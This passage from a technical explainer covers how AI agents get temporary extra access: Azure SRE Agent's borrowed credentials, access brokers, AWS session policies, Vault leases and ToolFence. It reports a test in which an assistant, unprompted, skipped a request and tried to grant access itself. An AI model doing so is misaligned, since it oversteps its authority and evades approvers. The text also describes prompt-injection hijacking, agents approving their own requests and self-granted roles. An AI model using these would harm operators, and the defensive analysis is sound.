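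Software libraries seem to be catching up faster. When Soormally wrote about the loop, there was already another proposed change to make the TypeScript library combine scopes. On 13 June, about six weeks before the specification came out, koic (2026) merged support for the new union rule into the official Ruby library. MCP's maintainers have also decided that major changes to the specification can't become final until the project's shared test suite covers them, which should make it harder for library developers to overlook a rule like this one.

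Even with an updated library, the application itself has to open the browser, wait for the user's consent and then continue the agent's task. Until the application supports this, the operator of an agent that lacks a scope has to either restart the authorization by hand or grant the scope in advance.

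## Borrowing a person's access for one task: Azure SRE Agent

An agent that lacks a permission can sometimes use the access of someone who has it. Under this on-behalf-of access, the agent acts with that person's permissions, and its own account stays the same. Microsoft recommends it when a signed-in user asks for an action and the service should enforce that user's permissions.

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is Microsoft's agent for keeping services running on its Azure cloud. When its own account can't do a task, it borrows a person's access for that task. Jain (2026), in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, reports that by March 2026 Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't show how often the agents borrowed a person's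 access.

### The agent's own account

Azure creates a managed identity for each agent. A managed identity is an account for software, and Azure handles its credentials so that nobody has to store a password or key. The identity gets its permissions from roles, which can cover one resource, a resource group (a collection of related resources) or a subscription, which can contain many groups.

According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the person who creates the agent chooses between two permission levels. A Reader agent can inspect resources, logs and metrics. A Privileged agent can also make changes to the types of resource in its assigned groups. Customers typically start with read-only investigation, according to a Microsoft employee's guide for web server operators in *azure sre agent*, Microsoft's collection of product articles.

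The Reader level isn't entirely read-only, though. Both levels give the agent a monitoring role across the subscription, which lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings. An operator who chose Reader to keep the agent from affecting production might not expect that it can close an alert that would have paged an engineer.

### Scaling an app, step by step

In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to scale a container app, which means changing its computing capacity. The agent's account has no permission to change the app.

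1. The agent tries the command with its managed identity, as it does for every command.
2. Azure refuses the command.
3. The agent explains the refusal and shows a "Grant permissions" button. The message warns that the command will run again with the person's credentials.
4. An authorized administrator clicks the button.
5. The agent runs the command again with a token that carries the administrator's permissions.
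6. The agent reports the result and names the administrator who granted the access. It then goes back to its managed identity.

The token in step 5 comes from OAuth's on-behalf-of flow. In this flow, an application exchanges a signed-in user's token for a second token that works with another service and carries the user's permissions.

The agent can't borrow access that the administrator doesn't have. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, if the administrator also lacks the necessary Azure role, the command fails again and the agent reports that permissions were granted but the action didn't run.

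### "Grant permissions" and "Approve action"

The agent shows a different button when its own account already has the permission but somebody still has to approve the change.

| Button | Does the agent's account have the permission? | Whose credentials run the command |
|---|---|---|
| Approve action | Yes | The agent's |
| Grant permissions | No | The administrator's |

"Approve action" appears in Review mode, where a person approves each change to Azure resources. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes changes without asking. But Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that the agent's permissions, not its mode, determine what it can access. An Autonomous agent with a Reader account therefore has to ask for temporary access before it can restart anything.

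This is easy to overlook because new incident response plans are Autonomous by default. *Execute Mitigations* describes an alert at 3:47 a.m. for an app whose memory use has reached 94%. The agent finds that a restart fixed a similar problem in January and proposes another. In Autonomous mode, it could restart the app immediately only if its account had permission. An agent with Reader permissions would finish the investigation, then wait for an administrator.

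Microsoft's documentation gives two names for the button that lets the agent borrow a person's credentials. The security overview calls it "Approve action", but the two pages that describe the prompt in detail call it "Grant permissions", which is probably the current label.

### Who can authorize the access

Only a person with the SRE Agent Administrator role can lend access, and only from a work or school account. Other users can see the request, but its buttons are disabled for them. The administrator also needs a suitable role on the Azure resource, which is assigned separately. Someone who owns the whole subscription can't approve anything if their only role in the agent is Author, the role for people who customise it.

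The person who asks for a change may not be the one who lends the access. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks for a configuration fix and a manager approves it. If the agent's account can't make the fix, the command runs with the manager's access, so the engineer may get a change they don't have permission to make themselves.

Without the manager's approval, this would be a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them. In an August 2026 engineering article, Microsoft says that a shared agent must never widen the authority of the person calling it. The manager's explicit approval makes the example compatible with that rule. But this protection depends on the manager's attention, which approval fatigue can weaken.

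### How broad the borrowed token is

The scope in the message is the name of an Azure API, such as `management.azure.com`, the address of Azure Resource Manager, which handles changes to most kinds of Azure resource. The documentation doesn't describe a token limited to the app that needs scaling. If the administrator can modify 20 resource groups, the token could presumably be used on all 20.

Most of the limits on the borrowed access come from Microsoft's software instead. It reruns the command that Azure refused and blocks deletions and any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. Microsoft says that a separate service holds the credentials and that they never enter the text the model works from. An injected instruction therefore shouldn't be able to make the model reveal the token. But if one of these controls failed, Azure would still accept other commands that the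 administrator's roles allow.

The blocked commands don't include role assignments, and *Execute Mitigations* lists `az role assignment create` among the commands the agent can run. A person with Azure's Owner role can assign roles, so an agent that borrowed an Owner's access could give itself more permissions permanently. Normally, the Owner would have to approve that command. An operator can also guard against this with a global deny rule for role assignments, or by having someone who can't assign roles lend the access.

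Borrowed access can also expose information. The agent may ask for a person's credentials just to read something its own account can't read. If it quotes what it finds, the reply stays in a conversation that everyone with the SRE Agent Reader role can view, including people who might not have access to the original data.

In November 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of a separate, read-only version of the agent, which avoids the risk of unwanted changes. It runs inside the Azure Container Apps portal and always uses the user's own identity. The user approves what it reads, and their Azure credentials stay in the browser.

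### Reuse during a deep investigation

In a deep investigation, the agent forms several hypotheses about a problem and tests each against evidence. Once an administrator has lent access, the agent can use the same borrowed token for every operation in that investigation. It can't use the token in other tasks or sessions, and it returns to its managed identity when the investigation ends.

Microsoft encrypts the token and stores it on the approval record, so the administrator doesn't have to answer a prompt each time the agent needs another log or setting. In an ordinary chat, "Grant permissions" lets one command run, which makes it close to an action approval. In a deep investigation, the stored token makes it a grant that also covers operations the agent hasn't proposed yet.

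The longer access is riskier because the agent may read a harmful injected instruction in a log while it still holds a token that lets it carry out that instruction. Review mode should still require approval for changes, but *Agent Permissions* doesn't specify how approval works once the agent has a reusable token. Operators should test this before an Owner lends the agent access for an investigation.

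Microsoft's accounts of when the access ends differ slightly. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says the agent returns to its own identity after "the operation" and doesn't mention reuse. The accounts agree if an operation can be a whole investigation. None of them gives the token's lifetime, says when Microsoft deletes it, or describes a way to revoke it early.

The agent's Outlook and Teams connectors borrow a person's access for much longer. The person signs in once, and Microsoft's *Agent Identity* explains that the connector stores their token. The agent can then send messages on that person's behalf without approval, even in Review mode.

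### Raising the agent's own role instead

Alternatively, someone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role on the resource group can give the managed identity a stronger role with one command.

| | Borrowing a person's access | Permanently raising the agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the agent's account | None | A new standing permission |
| What the access covers | Potentially everything the person can do through the Azure API | The actions and resources in the role |
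| When it ends | After one command or one deep investigation | When someone removes it |
| Who must be available | An eligible administrator, each time | Nobody in Autonomous mode; an approver in Review mode |

Although borrowed access is brief, it may be broader than a permanent role. For the maintenance agent, an operator could create a custom role that adds only the right to restart one service. In Autonomous mode, the agent could then restart the service at 3 a.m. without waking anyone, and a mistake could cause an unnecessary restart but not a configuration change. This seems better than borrowing an administrator's access when the operator can predict the action. Borrowing makes more sense for rare changes that nobody anticipated.

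Microsoft's ready-made contributor roles are much broader. The Contributor role on a resource group lets the agent manage everything in it. Microsoft suggests starting with a single resource and using subscription-wide access only for development and testing.

A standing role also makes the approval settings more important. Any user can add a rule for one conversation that lets matching tools run without approval, even in Review mode. An agent with a contributor role could then make a change that no administrator had approved. If the agent had only a Reader account, Azure would still refuse the command, and only an administrator could lend the missing access.

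*Agent Permissions* warns that operators can't remove individual permissions, only whole resource groups. Azure lets an administrator delete a single role assignment, so the warning presumably applies to the agent's own settings. An operator could also give the agent's account a temporary role, which the next section covers.

### Who appears in the logs

When the agent uses a manager's credentials, Azure receives a request with the manager's identity. A log that recorded only that identity would make it look as if the manager had scaled the app by hand. Investigators need the log to name both the agent that made the change and the manager whose access made it possible, as well as the engineer if the engineer made the request.

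The result in the conversation shows the name of the person who granted the temporary permissions. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event in the searchable logs, including Azure commands and approval decisions. Each event has the agent's ID and the conversation's ID, but the documented fields don't include the approver's name or the identity that ran the command.

*User Roles and Permissions*, however, says the audit shows who approved an action and which identity the agent used. This information may be in fields that Microsoft hasn't documented, since its sample query for approvals returns a block of data without listing the contents. An operator can check by having an administrator lend access for a harmless change, then searching the logs for that conversation's ID.

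Microsoft can already put both identities in the credential. In its Agent Service, a separate product, the on-behalf-of flow produces a token that carries the agent's identity and the user's permissions. Audit logs in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can also mark events that involve an agent identity. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that Azure SRE Agent would have its own Entra agent identity when it works in Teams. If the borrowed-access flow also used that identity, administrators could more reliably tell the agent's actions from the manager's.

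## Requesting short-lived access from a broker

An agent that borrows an administrator's access has to wait until the administrator is available. An agent can often avoid this wait by requesting access from a broker, a program that applies a policy to each request and issues credentials that expire. If the operator has already written a suitable policy, the maintenance agent can get permission to restart the service at 3 a.m. without waking anyone.

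### From request to expiry

Suppose the service hangs and the maintenance agent, which has only read access, asks the broker for permission to restart it.

1. The agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. It names the resource, the action, the duration and the reason. For example, it might ask to restart the checkout service, within the next 15 minutes, because the health check has failed since 2:54 a.m.
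3. The broker compares the request with its policy and approves it, refuses it or refers it to a person.
4. If the answer is yes, the broker issues a credential that covers the restart and expires after 15 minutes.
5. The software that runs the agent uses the credential to restart the service.
6. The credential expires, and the agent has only its read access again.

An agent seems to need a credential before it can request one from the broker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the bootstrap paradox and resolves it by separating identity from authority. One credential identifies the program making the request. The broker issues a second credential, which grants permission to act, only after evaluating the request. Someone who stole the identity credential could send requests, but the broker would still check them against the policy before granting access.

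A policy for the maintenance agent might look like this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Restart the service while an independent monitor reports it down | Approve for 15 minutes |
| Restart the service while the monitor reports it healthy | Refer to the on-call engineer |
| Change the service's configuration | Refer to the on-call engineer |
| Delete the service or change anyone's permissions | Refuse |

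The rules don't depend on the agent's stated reason, because the model writes it and an injected instruction could influence it. For requests that go to a person, Parkinson and colleagues similarly recommend showing the approver an explanation built from facts the broker holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, instead of the agent's own account.

IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* describes this kind of routing as common practice. The system approves routine requests automatically and sends sensitive ones to a person. IBM also describes a "break-glass" route for emergencies, such as a production system failing overnight when nobody can approve a request. This route grants higher access at once, for a short time, with heavy logging and an immediate alert. An operator would need to decide whether an agent may use it, because an agent that could declare its own emergencies could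 avoid the normal policy at any time.

Microsoft sells a version of this process in Entra, its identity system. An administrator creates an access package, a bundle of group memberships, directory roles or API permissions. According to Microsoft, an agent can request a package itself programmatically. The approvers named in the package's policy review the request in up to three stages, and the resulting access has an end date. Before that date, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. An extension can require new approval. The administrator chooses the contents of a package in advance, so an agent that needs only one permission in a package gets everything in it.

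### Keeping the identity and changing the permissions

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft says that most real deployments keep the agent's identity stable and limit how long its privileges last. The agent has a minimal everyday role and gets any further access just in time, through a temporary role or a short-lived token. Microsoft recommends against creating a new account for every task and deleting it afterwards.

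With a stable identity, investigators can search the logs for one name and disable one account in an emergency, and the operator can assign a named owner. Microsoft also recommends recording the role and effective scope for each action, since the identity alone doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

Microsoft's guidance also describes how permissions grow without a broker. A team gives an agent a broad Reader role because the work seems read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone grants broader write access than the fixes require, and nobody revisits it. Microsoft suggests separate roles for gathering evidence and for making changes. With a broker, the maintenance agent could keep the reading role permanently and request the one for making changes.

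### How AWS narrows a role

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. The broker calls `AssumeRole`, an operation in the Security Token Service (STS), and receives a temporary credential for that role.

The broker can attach a session policy to the call. The new credential allows only actions that both the role and the session policy allow. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which a role can list, read, write and delete the files in one storage area, and the session policy allows all of these except deletion. The last row below is an addition to AWS's example.

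| Action | In the role? | In the session policy? | Allowed by the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read and write files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete files | Yes | No | No |
| Restart a server | No | Yes | No |

A session policy can't add permissions to a role. Even if a misled agent got the broker to write a very broad session policy, the credential couldn't exceed the role's permissions.

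Suppose the maintenance agent's service runs on one virtual machine, and the operator has a role that can restart any machine in the account. The broker could pass this session policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:RebootInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0123456789abcdef0"
  }]
}
```

The resulting credential can restart only that machine. It doesn't include the agent's usual read access, because a program that assumes a role gives up its original permissions while it uses the new credential. The agent's software can keep both credentials and use the new one only for the restart. Under the Model Context Protocol's step-up procedure, by contrast, each new token usually includes the earlier scopes too.

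The session policy is optional, so an agent that could call `AssumeRole` itself could leave the policy out and receive a credential for every machine. The operator therefore has to configure the role so that only the broker can assume it.

An operator can also protect a resource from every role at once. In the same AWS documentation, a policy on the storage area denies deletion to everyone. An explicit denial takes precedence over any permission, so no temporary credential could delete a file there, even if the broker had approved the deletion.

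### How long an AWS credential lasts

The broker chooses the lifetime when it requests the credential, within limits set by AWS.

| How the broker gets the credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AssumeRole` | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The role's own limit |
| `GetFederationToken`, called by an ordinary user account | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |

An administrator can set a role's maximum session length from 1 to 12 hours, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. But a program that uses one role's credential to assume another role can get at most one hour. If a broker's developer forgot to specify a duration, the broker would issue one-hour credentials, four times as long as necessary.

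Even the 15-minute minimum is long for a restart. If the restart takes one minute, the agent could restart the machine several more times in the 14 minutes before the credential expires, because STS has no setting to limit the number of uses.

One way around this is for the broker to make the change itself, so that the agent never holds a credential that can change production. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. The broker receives a signed approval and checks that it hasn't been used before and that the target system hasn't changed since the approval was signed. It then obtains a temporary credential and calls AWS. The next section covers approvals tied to one exact action.

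The broker can control the agent's changes only if the agent has no other way to make them. He and Yu state that AWS must reject changes from everyone except the broker, the sessions it creates, and separately controlled emergency accounts. If an old access key with write permission remains in the agent's environment, the agent can use it to bypass the broker.

He and Yu also report using 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, compared with AWS's 900-second minimum. The Kubernetes figure deserves some caution, because Kubernetes has normally rejected requests for service account tokens lasting less than 600 seconds.

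### What revocation requires in AWS

If the maintenance agent receives a 15-minute credential at 3:00, and the engineer wakes up at 3:04 and sees the agent restarting the machine repeatedly, the credential is valid for another 11 minutes.

The engineer can't simply cancel it. As AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains, AWS ends sessions early by attaching a new policy to the role. The policy denies every action to anyone who assumed the role before a certain time. This has several consequences:

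- **Everyone who is using the role loses access.** If four other agents assumed the same role, their work stops too, and they have to request new credentials.
- **The block reaches slightly into the future.** AWS also denies sessions that start within about 30 seconds of the revocation, because the new policy takes time to spread through its systems.
- **The engineer needs the permission `PutRolePolicy` for that role.** This permission also allows its holder to add other policies to the role, so anything that can revoke sessions this way could also widen them. An agent should never have it.

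If each agent had its own role, revoking one agent's access would not interrupt the others. Alternatively, the broker can attach a unique tag to each session, as He and Yu's design does. An administrator could then write a denial that matches only that tag.

Revocation is easier before the broker has issued anything. He and Yu's broker keeps a counter that administrators can advance to invalidate all earlier approvals. The broker checks for changes every five seconds, and if it loses contact with the revocation service, it soon starts refusing every request. An attacker therefore can't use an outdated approval by cutting the broker off from that service. But a network failure could also stop the maintenance agent from getting the access it needs to repair the failure, which is a good reason to keep a way for people to get access in an emergency.

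### Leases in HashiCorp Vault

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing secrets, revokes credentials as a routine operation. Whenever Vault creates a credential for a client, it also creates a lease, a record with an ID and a time limit. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that revoking a lease invalidates the credential immediately and prevents renewal. If the credential is an AWS access key, Vault deletes the key from AWS.

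| | Temporary AWS role credential | AWS access key leased from Vault |
|---|---|---|
| What ends it normally | Its expiry time | Vault deletes the key when the lease expires |
| How to end it early | Attach a deny policy to the role | Revoke the lease |
| Who else is affected | Everyone with an earlier session in the same role, unless the policy is more specific | Nobody, if each client has its own key |
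| Can the client extend it? | No, it needs a new credential | Yes, if Vault allows renewal |

In the 3:04 a.m. example, the engineer could revoke one lease without affecting the other agents. The software that runs the agent could also revoke the lease as soon as the restart succeeds, so the permission would last about a minute. During an intrusion, an administrator can revoke many leases at once, such as those for every AWS key Vault has issued.

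A client can shorten a lease by renewing it. Vault counts the requested time from the moment of renewal, so a client with 50 minutes left can request five, and the credential will normally expire sooner. Vault may ignore the requested time, so the client needs to check the lease duration it received.

Vault can only delete credentials that exist as separate records in the other system. AWS keeps no such record for a temporary role credential, so a lease on one wouldn't provide the same control. Vault also has to be available when a lease ends to delete the access key, whereas a temporary role credential expires even if the broker has crashed. For a task that takes a few minutes, automatic expiry may matter more than early revocation.

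### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the total time for which an agent holds an extra permission. To calculate it, add the lifetimes of the grants:

exposure = lifetime of grant 1 + lifetime of grant 2 + … + lifetime of grant *n*

If the maintenance agent needs to restart the service 12 times in a 30-day month and receives a 15-minute credential each time, it has restart access for 12 × 15 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours, that month. With a standing permission, it would have access for all 30 × 24 = 720 hours.

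| How the agent holds the restart permission | Exposure in 30 days | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 leases, each revoked after 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.06% |
| 12 credentials of 15 minutes | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| 12 credentials of 1 hour (the AWS default) | 12 hours | 1.7% |
| 12 credentials of 12 hours (the longest a role allows) | 144 hours | 20% |
| Standing permission | 720 hours | 100% |

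The sum should use the time each credential stops working, which can be later than the end of the approval. AWS's *Solution workflow* gives an example from Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM), a broker that lets employees request access to AWS accounts. An approver might grant access from 2:00 to 3:00. If the employee starts a one-hour session at 2:59, it may keep working until 3:59, which makes the total exposure almost two hours. For this reason, TEAM keeps logging for an hour after the approved period ends.

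If two grants of the same permission overlap, the sum counts the overlap twice. This overstates how long the agent could use the permission, but is appropriate for measuring the risk of a leak, since there are two credentials to steal during that time.

### Why lower exposure doesn't limit harm within a grant

The drop from 720 hours to 3 matters most when something goes wrong at a time unrelated to the agent's work. Suppose an attacker copies everything on the agent's machine at a random time during the month. If the agent has a standing permission, the copy always includes a credential that can restart the service. If it uses 15-minute credentials that don't overlap, the copy has about a 0.4% chance of including a valid one, which would work for at most 15 minutes.

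Prompt injection is different because it happens while the agent is working. If the agent reads a malicious instruction just after receiving a credential, it doesn't help that the agent has no access for the other 717 hours of the month. An agent that makes a call every five seconds can make 180 calls in 15 minutes, and one call may be enough to delete a database. Parkinson and colleagues say of their own proposal that limiting exposure doesn't limit harm, since an agent can disclose data in seconds.

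The exposure figure can also understate the risk if the broker approves every restart automatically. The recorded exposure is 3 hours, but a misled agent could have got the permission at any time in the 720 hours.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an exposure budget that the broker enforces. Each minute of extra access uses up some of the budget, at the weights given in the first section, and the budget refills slowly. Access uses up the budget faster when the agent requests it repeatedly. More powerful permissions also have shorter maximum leases. In their example, the maximum is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When the budget runs out, the broker withdraws all the extra permissions. The agent can also give them up early to save budget.

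In one simulation, for example, a coding assistant's user has 48 private repositories. The assistant reads a malicious instruction and starts requesting read access to one private repository per minute. It gets access to eight before the budget is too low for a ninth. The broker then combines the remaining requests into a single question for the owner, who sees that an agent meant to summarise public issues is asking for access to 22 private repositories. The budget runs out about 10 minutes later, and the assistant loses access to all eight.

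By then it had held each of the eight for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read them. It couldn't publish the code because a separate rule bars any session that has read both untrusted text and private data from writing to a public place. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible, and they haven't tested the idea with a real agent. A misled agent could also deliberately use up the budget, leaving none for legitimate work.

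They conclude that an operator shouldn't rely on a time limit for actions that nobody can undo. The agent should either never have permission for those actions or need approval each time it takes one.

### The assistant that tried to skip the request

A broker also needs protection from the agents that use it. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file access requests for employees. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried to call the permission endpoint, the part of the system that changes who has access.

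This is one practitioner's account of one test. Vuppala doesn't identify the model or product, or say how often this happened or whether the call succeeded. Still, the behavior resembles the overeager actions that OpenAI and Anthropic use to test their reviewers.

Vuppala's remedy is to authorize the assistant to submit one request, and only one time. He explains it with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who wants to view a customer's usage dashboard.

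1. The system takes Emily's identity from her login and finds the exact dashboard. If two match, the assistant asks her to choose.
2. A policy check confirms that she may request viewing access.
3. The assistant shows Emily what it will submit, and she confirms.
4. The system records the assistant, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
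5. The request system compares the assistant's submission with that record and accepts it once.
6. The designated approver decides. If the answer is yes, a separate provisioning service makes the change, using the details in the record and nothing the assistant says.

The assistant's authority expires if unused. If the system saves the request but the reply gets lost, the assistant can resend the request and receive the original tracking number without creating a duplicate. A request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation from Emily.

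Suppose Emily then says the owner is away and asks the assistant to give her access directly. The assistant may try, as the real one did, but the dashboard application rejects the attempt because the assistant's connection can only check permissions. Only the provisioning service has the credential to change them. The rejection goes into a log that the assistant can't edit.

Short-lived credentials alone wouldn't have prevented the original problem. Vuppala says developers sometimes let an assistant use a shared administrator account to make a demonstration work. If this assistant had used one, it could have given Emily permanent access in one call, and the log would have shown only the administrator account.

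Vuppala suggests testing such a system with the same login and urgent message under different conditions. Emily's access should change when the approver agrees but not when the assistant tries to grant it directly. When the tester simulates a lost reply, the system should still create exactly one request. The test takes little effort, and an operator could run the first two checks against the maintenance agent's broker with a restart in place of the dashboard.

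### Stopping the requester from approving itself

As with any grant, the agent that asks must not be able to approve the request, or the broker only adds a delay.

TEAM applies this rule to people. An approver can ask for access like anyone else but can't approve their own request. In March 2025, AWS disclosed in *Issue with Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* that TEAM didn't check its input properly, so a user could modify a valid request and fake an approval. Version 1.2.2 fixed the flaw, and the bulletin doesn't mention anyone exploiting it. The flaw shows that the server has to check who sent each approval, because hiding the "approve" button from the requester isn't enough. This check matters even more with agents, which can call a server directly and try many variations quickly.

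An agent that works on a person's computer may also be able to act through that person's login. If the person has the broker's approval page open in a browser that the agent can control, the agent can click "approve", and the broker will record the person as the approver. Vuppala therefore recommends that riskier requests require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey.

A passkey is a login credential based on a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the person's device, and the server has the matching public key. To confirm a request, the server sends a random challenge. The person unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The server checks the signature with the public key. Each challenge is different, so a recorded response can't be reused.

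The developer embesozzi describes a prototype that adds this step to Claude Code. When the agent attempts a protected administrative action, a policy check pauses the work and the server issues a challenge. A script on the user's computer passes the challenge to the passkey, the user approves in the terminal, and the action continues once the server verifies the signature. The developer's company, TwoGenIdentity, builds this kind of software. The description includes no measurements of how users respond to the prompts.

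The signature is good evidence that someone with access to the device responded to that challenge. It shows consent to a particular action only if the server also records which action the challenge was for and allows nothing else. embesozzi says the framework ties each approval to one specific action.

It is harder to prove that the person knew what they were approving. In the prototype, the prompt appears in the terminal where the agent works. If the agent could modify the script, it might display a harmless description next to the challenge for a dangerous action, and the signature would still be valid. Showing the broker's record on a phone or another device that the agent can't reach would reduce this risk. Even then, approval fatigue could lead someone to touch the fingerprint reader without reading the request.

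### How fast brokers are and how often they approve automatically

There is little independent evidence about either question. The most specific claims come from the *State of Identity Governance & Access Report 2026* by Opal, which sells access management software. The report contrasts companies that take "days to weeks" to approve access with better-prepared ones that take "minutes or seconds" because automated approvals handle most requests. It also reports 86,000 time-bound requests at one customer, the data company Databricks.

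These claims make it plausible that automatic approval is much faster than a ticket queue, as one would expect, but they are too vague for comparing designs. "Most requests" could mean 51% or 99%, and the maintenance agent would have to wait for a person much more often at 51%. As with the approval rates for permission prompts, a high share also doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

### How temporary access becomes permanent

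Microsoft warns in its July guidance that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, but gives no data on how often this happens. Parkinson and colleagues cite two studies of excess permissions. One vendor found that accounts across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures show that unused permissions are very common, but not how many began as temporary grants that nobody removed.

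An expiry time stops an agent from keeping a temporary permission, but the agent can still use that permission to create a lasting one. AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* describes how a software supplier can request access to a customer's account for up to 12 hours, or 4 if the account's root user approves it. The request can include creating a role for ongoing work, which remains after the temporary access ends. The customer knowingly approves this. An agent with a 15-minute credential that allows it to create roles or access keys might give itself lasting access without anyone noticing, so a broker's policy should treat those permissions as permanent grants.

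It is sometimes reasonable to turn a temporary permission into a standing one. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the system ask the owner about doing this when an agent has requested the same permission in most of its recent tasks. They also propose removing standing permissions that the agent no longer uses. They add that frequent use shows the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time. Twelve restarts in a month might qualify the maintenance agent for such a review, although it might be better for the owner to find out why the service keeps hanging.

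## Granting one exact action: ToolFence and commit-time authorization

A 15-minute credential for restarting a server lets an agent restart it several times, and a rule that allows a payment tool usually lets the agent pay anyone. Two research designs from 2026 allow narrower grants. ToolFence can limit a grant to particular argument values, a number of uses and a stage of the task. At the moment a change takes effect, commit-time authorization checks that the approval still holds and covers that exact change.

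### ToolFence's initial plan

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses a kind of prompt injection that it calls within-tool hijacking. The attacker lets the agent use the right tool but changes a value that the agent passes to it. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, a malicious message might lead it to send the money to Mallory instead. A rule that allows the payment tool would permit both payments.

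Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model turns the user's request into a plan. This model receives only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so a malicious document can't influence the plan. For each tool the task needs, the plan gives the type of effect (such as reading data or moving money), how many times the tool may be used, and a rule for each argument.

| Type of argument | Where the value must come from | Example |
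|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The user's request or a trusted record | The recipient, BillPay |
| Derived | The output of a named tool in the current session | An amount in a bill that the user named |
| Free | Anywhere | The wording of a payment note |

ToolFence replaces the model's label for each effect with the one from the reviewed list, so the model can't disguise a payment as a harmless lookup.

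### One payment through the Petri net

ToolFence uses a Petri net to track which calls the task currently allows. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in places, and a step can happen only when the right tokens are in the right places. In ToolFence's version, each token also carries data, such as a recipient and an amount.

The net has three kinds of place. One holds the current stage of the task, another holds the agent's permissions, and the third holds information that tools have returned. Ordinary software checks each proposed call against the net:

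```
allowed = right stage
          AND right tool and effect
          AND every value follows its rule
          AND at least one use left
```

In the payment example, the permission token allows one payment of $100 to BillPay. The net also contains the name Mallory, but only as information that a tool returned.

| Proposed call, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay Mallory $100 | Refused, because the recipient doesn't match |
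| Pay BillPay $100 | Allowed, because all four conditions hold |
| Pay BillPay $100 again | Refused, because no uses are left |

ToolFence reserves the single use before it runs the payment tool. When a receipt confirms the payment, ToolFence marks the use as spent and moves the task to its next stage. If the payment definitely didn't happen, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unclear, the use stays reserved, so a lost reply can't lead to a second payment.

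Nothing the agent reads can create a permission token. Only the initial plan or an approved grant can do that.

### When the plan omits a step

A user might ask an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent's initial plan includes finding the file but not sending the reply.

1. The agent proposes sending the email. ToolFence finds no permission for this and refuses the call.
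2. ToolFence records a pending proposal with the exact arguments, the task and its current stage. The proposal can also request a number of uses. It doesn't give the agent any permission yet.
3. A second language model, which works separately from the agent, approves or vetoes the proposal.
4. After an approval, ToolFence issues a contract for this task. The contract adds a permission token to the net, with a limited number of uses, and a rule for when the agent may use it.
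5. The agent has to propose the call again. ToolFence checks it against the net like any other call.

A contract for one use is a grant, but it gives the agent little more than an action approval would.

Li and colleagues describe the review in step 3 in two ways. In the main text, the reviewer receives the exact values, but the prompt in the appendix gives only a pattern, such as "send an email to an address from the user's request". The prompt also includes a warning that a grant covers a class of future calls. In the appendix version, the reviewer never approves one specific email, though ToolFence still checks the actual values before each call.

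### How ToolFence performed

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four existing benchmarks, all with simulated tools. They ran the agent on four models: Qwen3-max, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows Qwen3-max's results with no defence and with ToolFence.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
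|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in emails, files and web pages | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB: injected tool results and false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 43.4% → 56.2% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 35.1% → 50.3% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

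ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could complete. Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but with CaMeL, Qwen3-max completed only 43.1% of the tasks without an attack.

ToolFence was also much faster than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

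The researchers then removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
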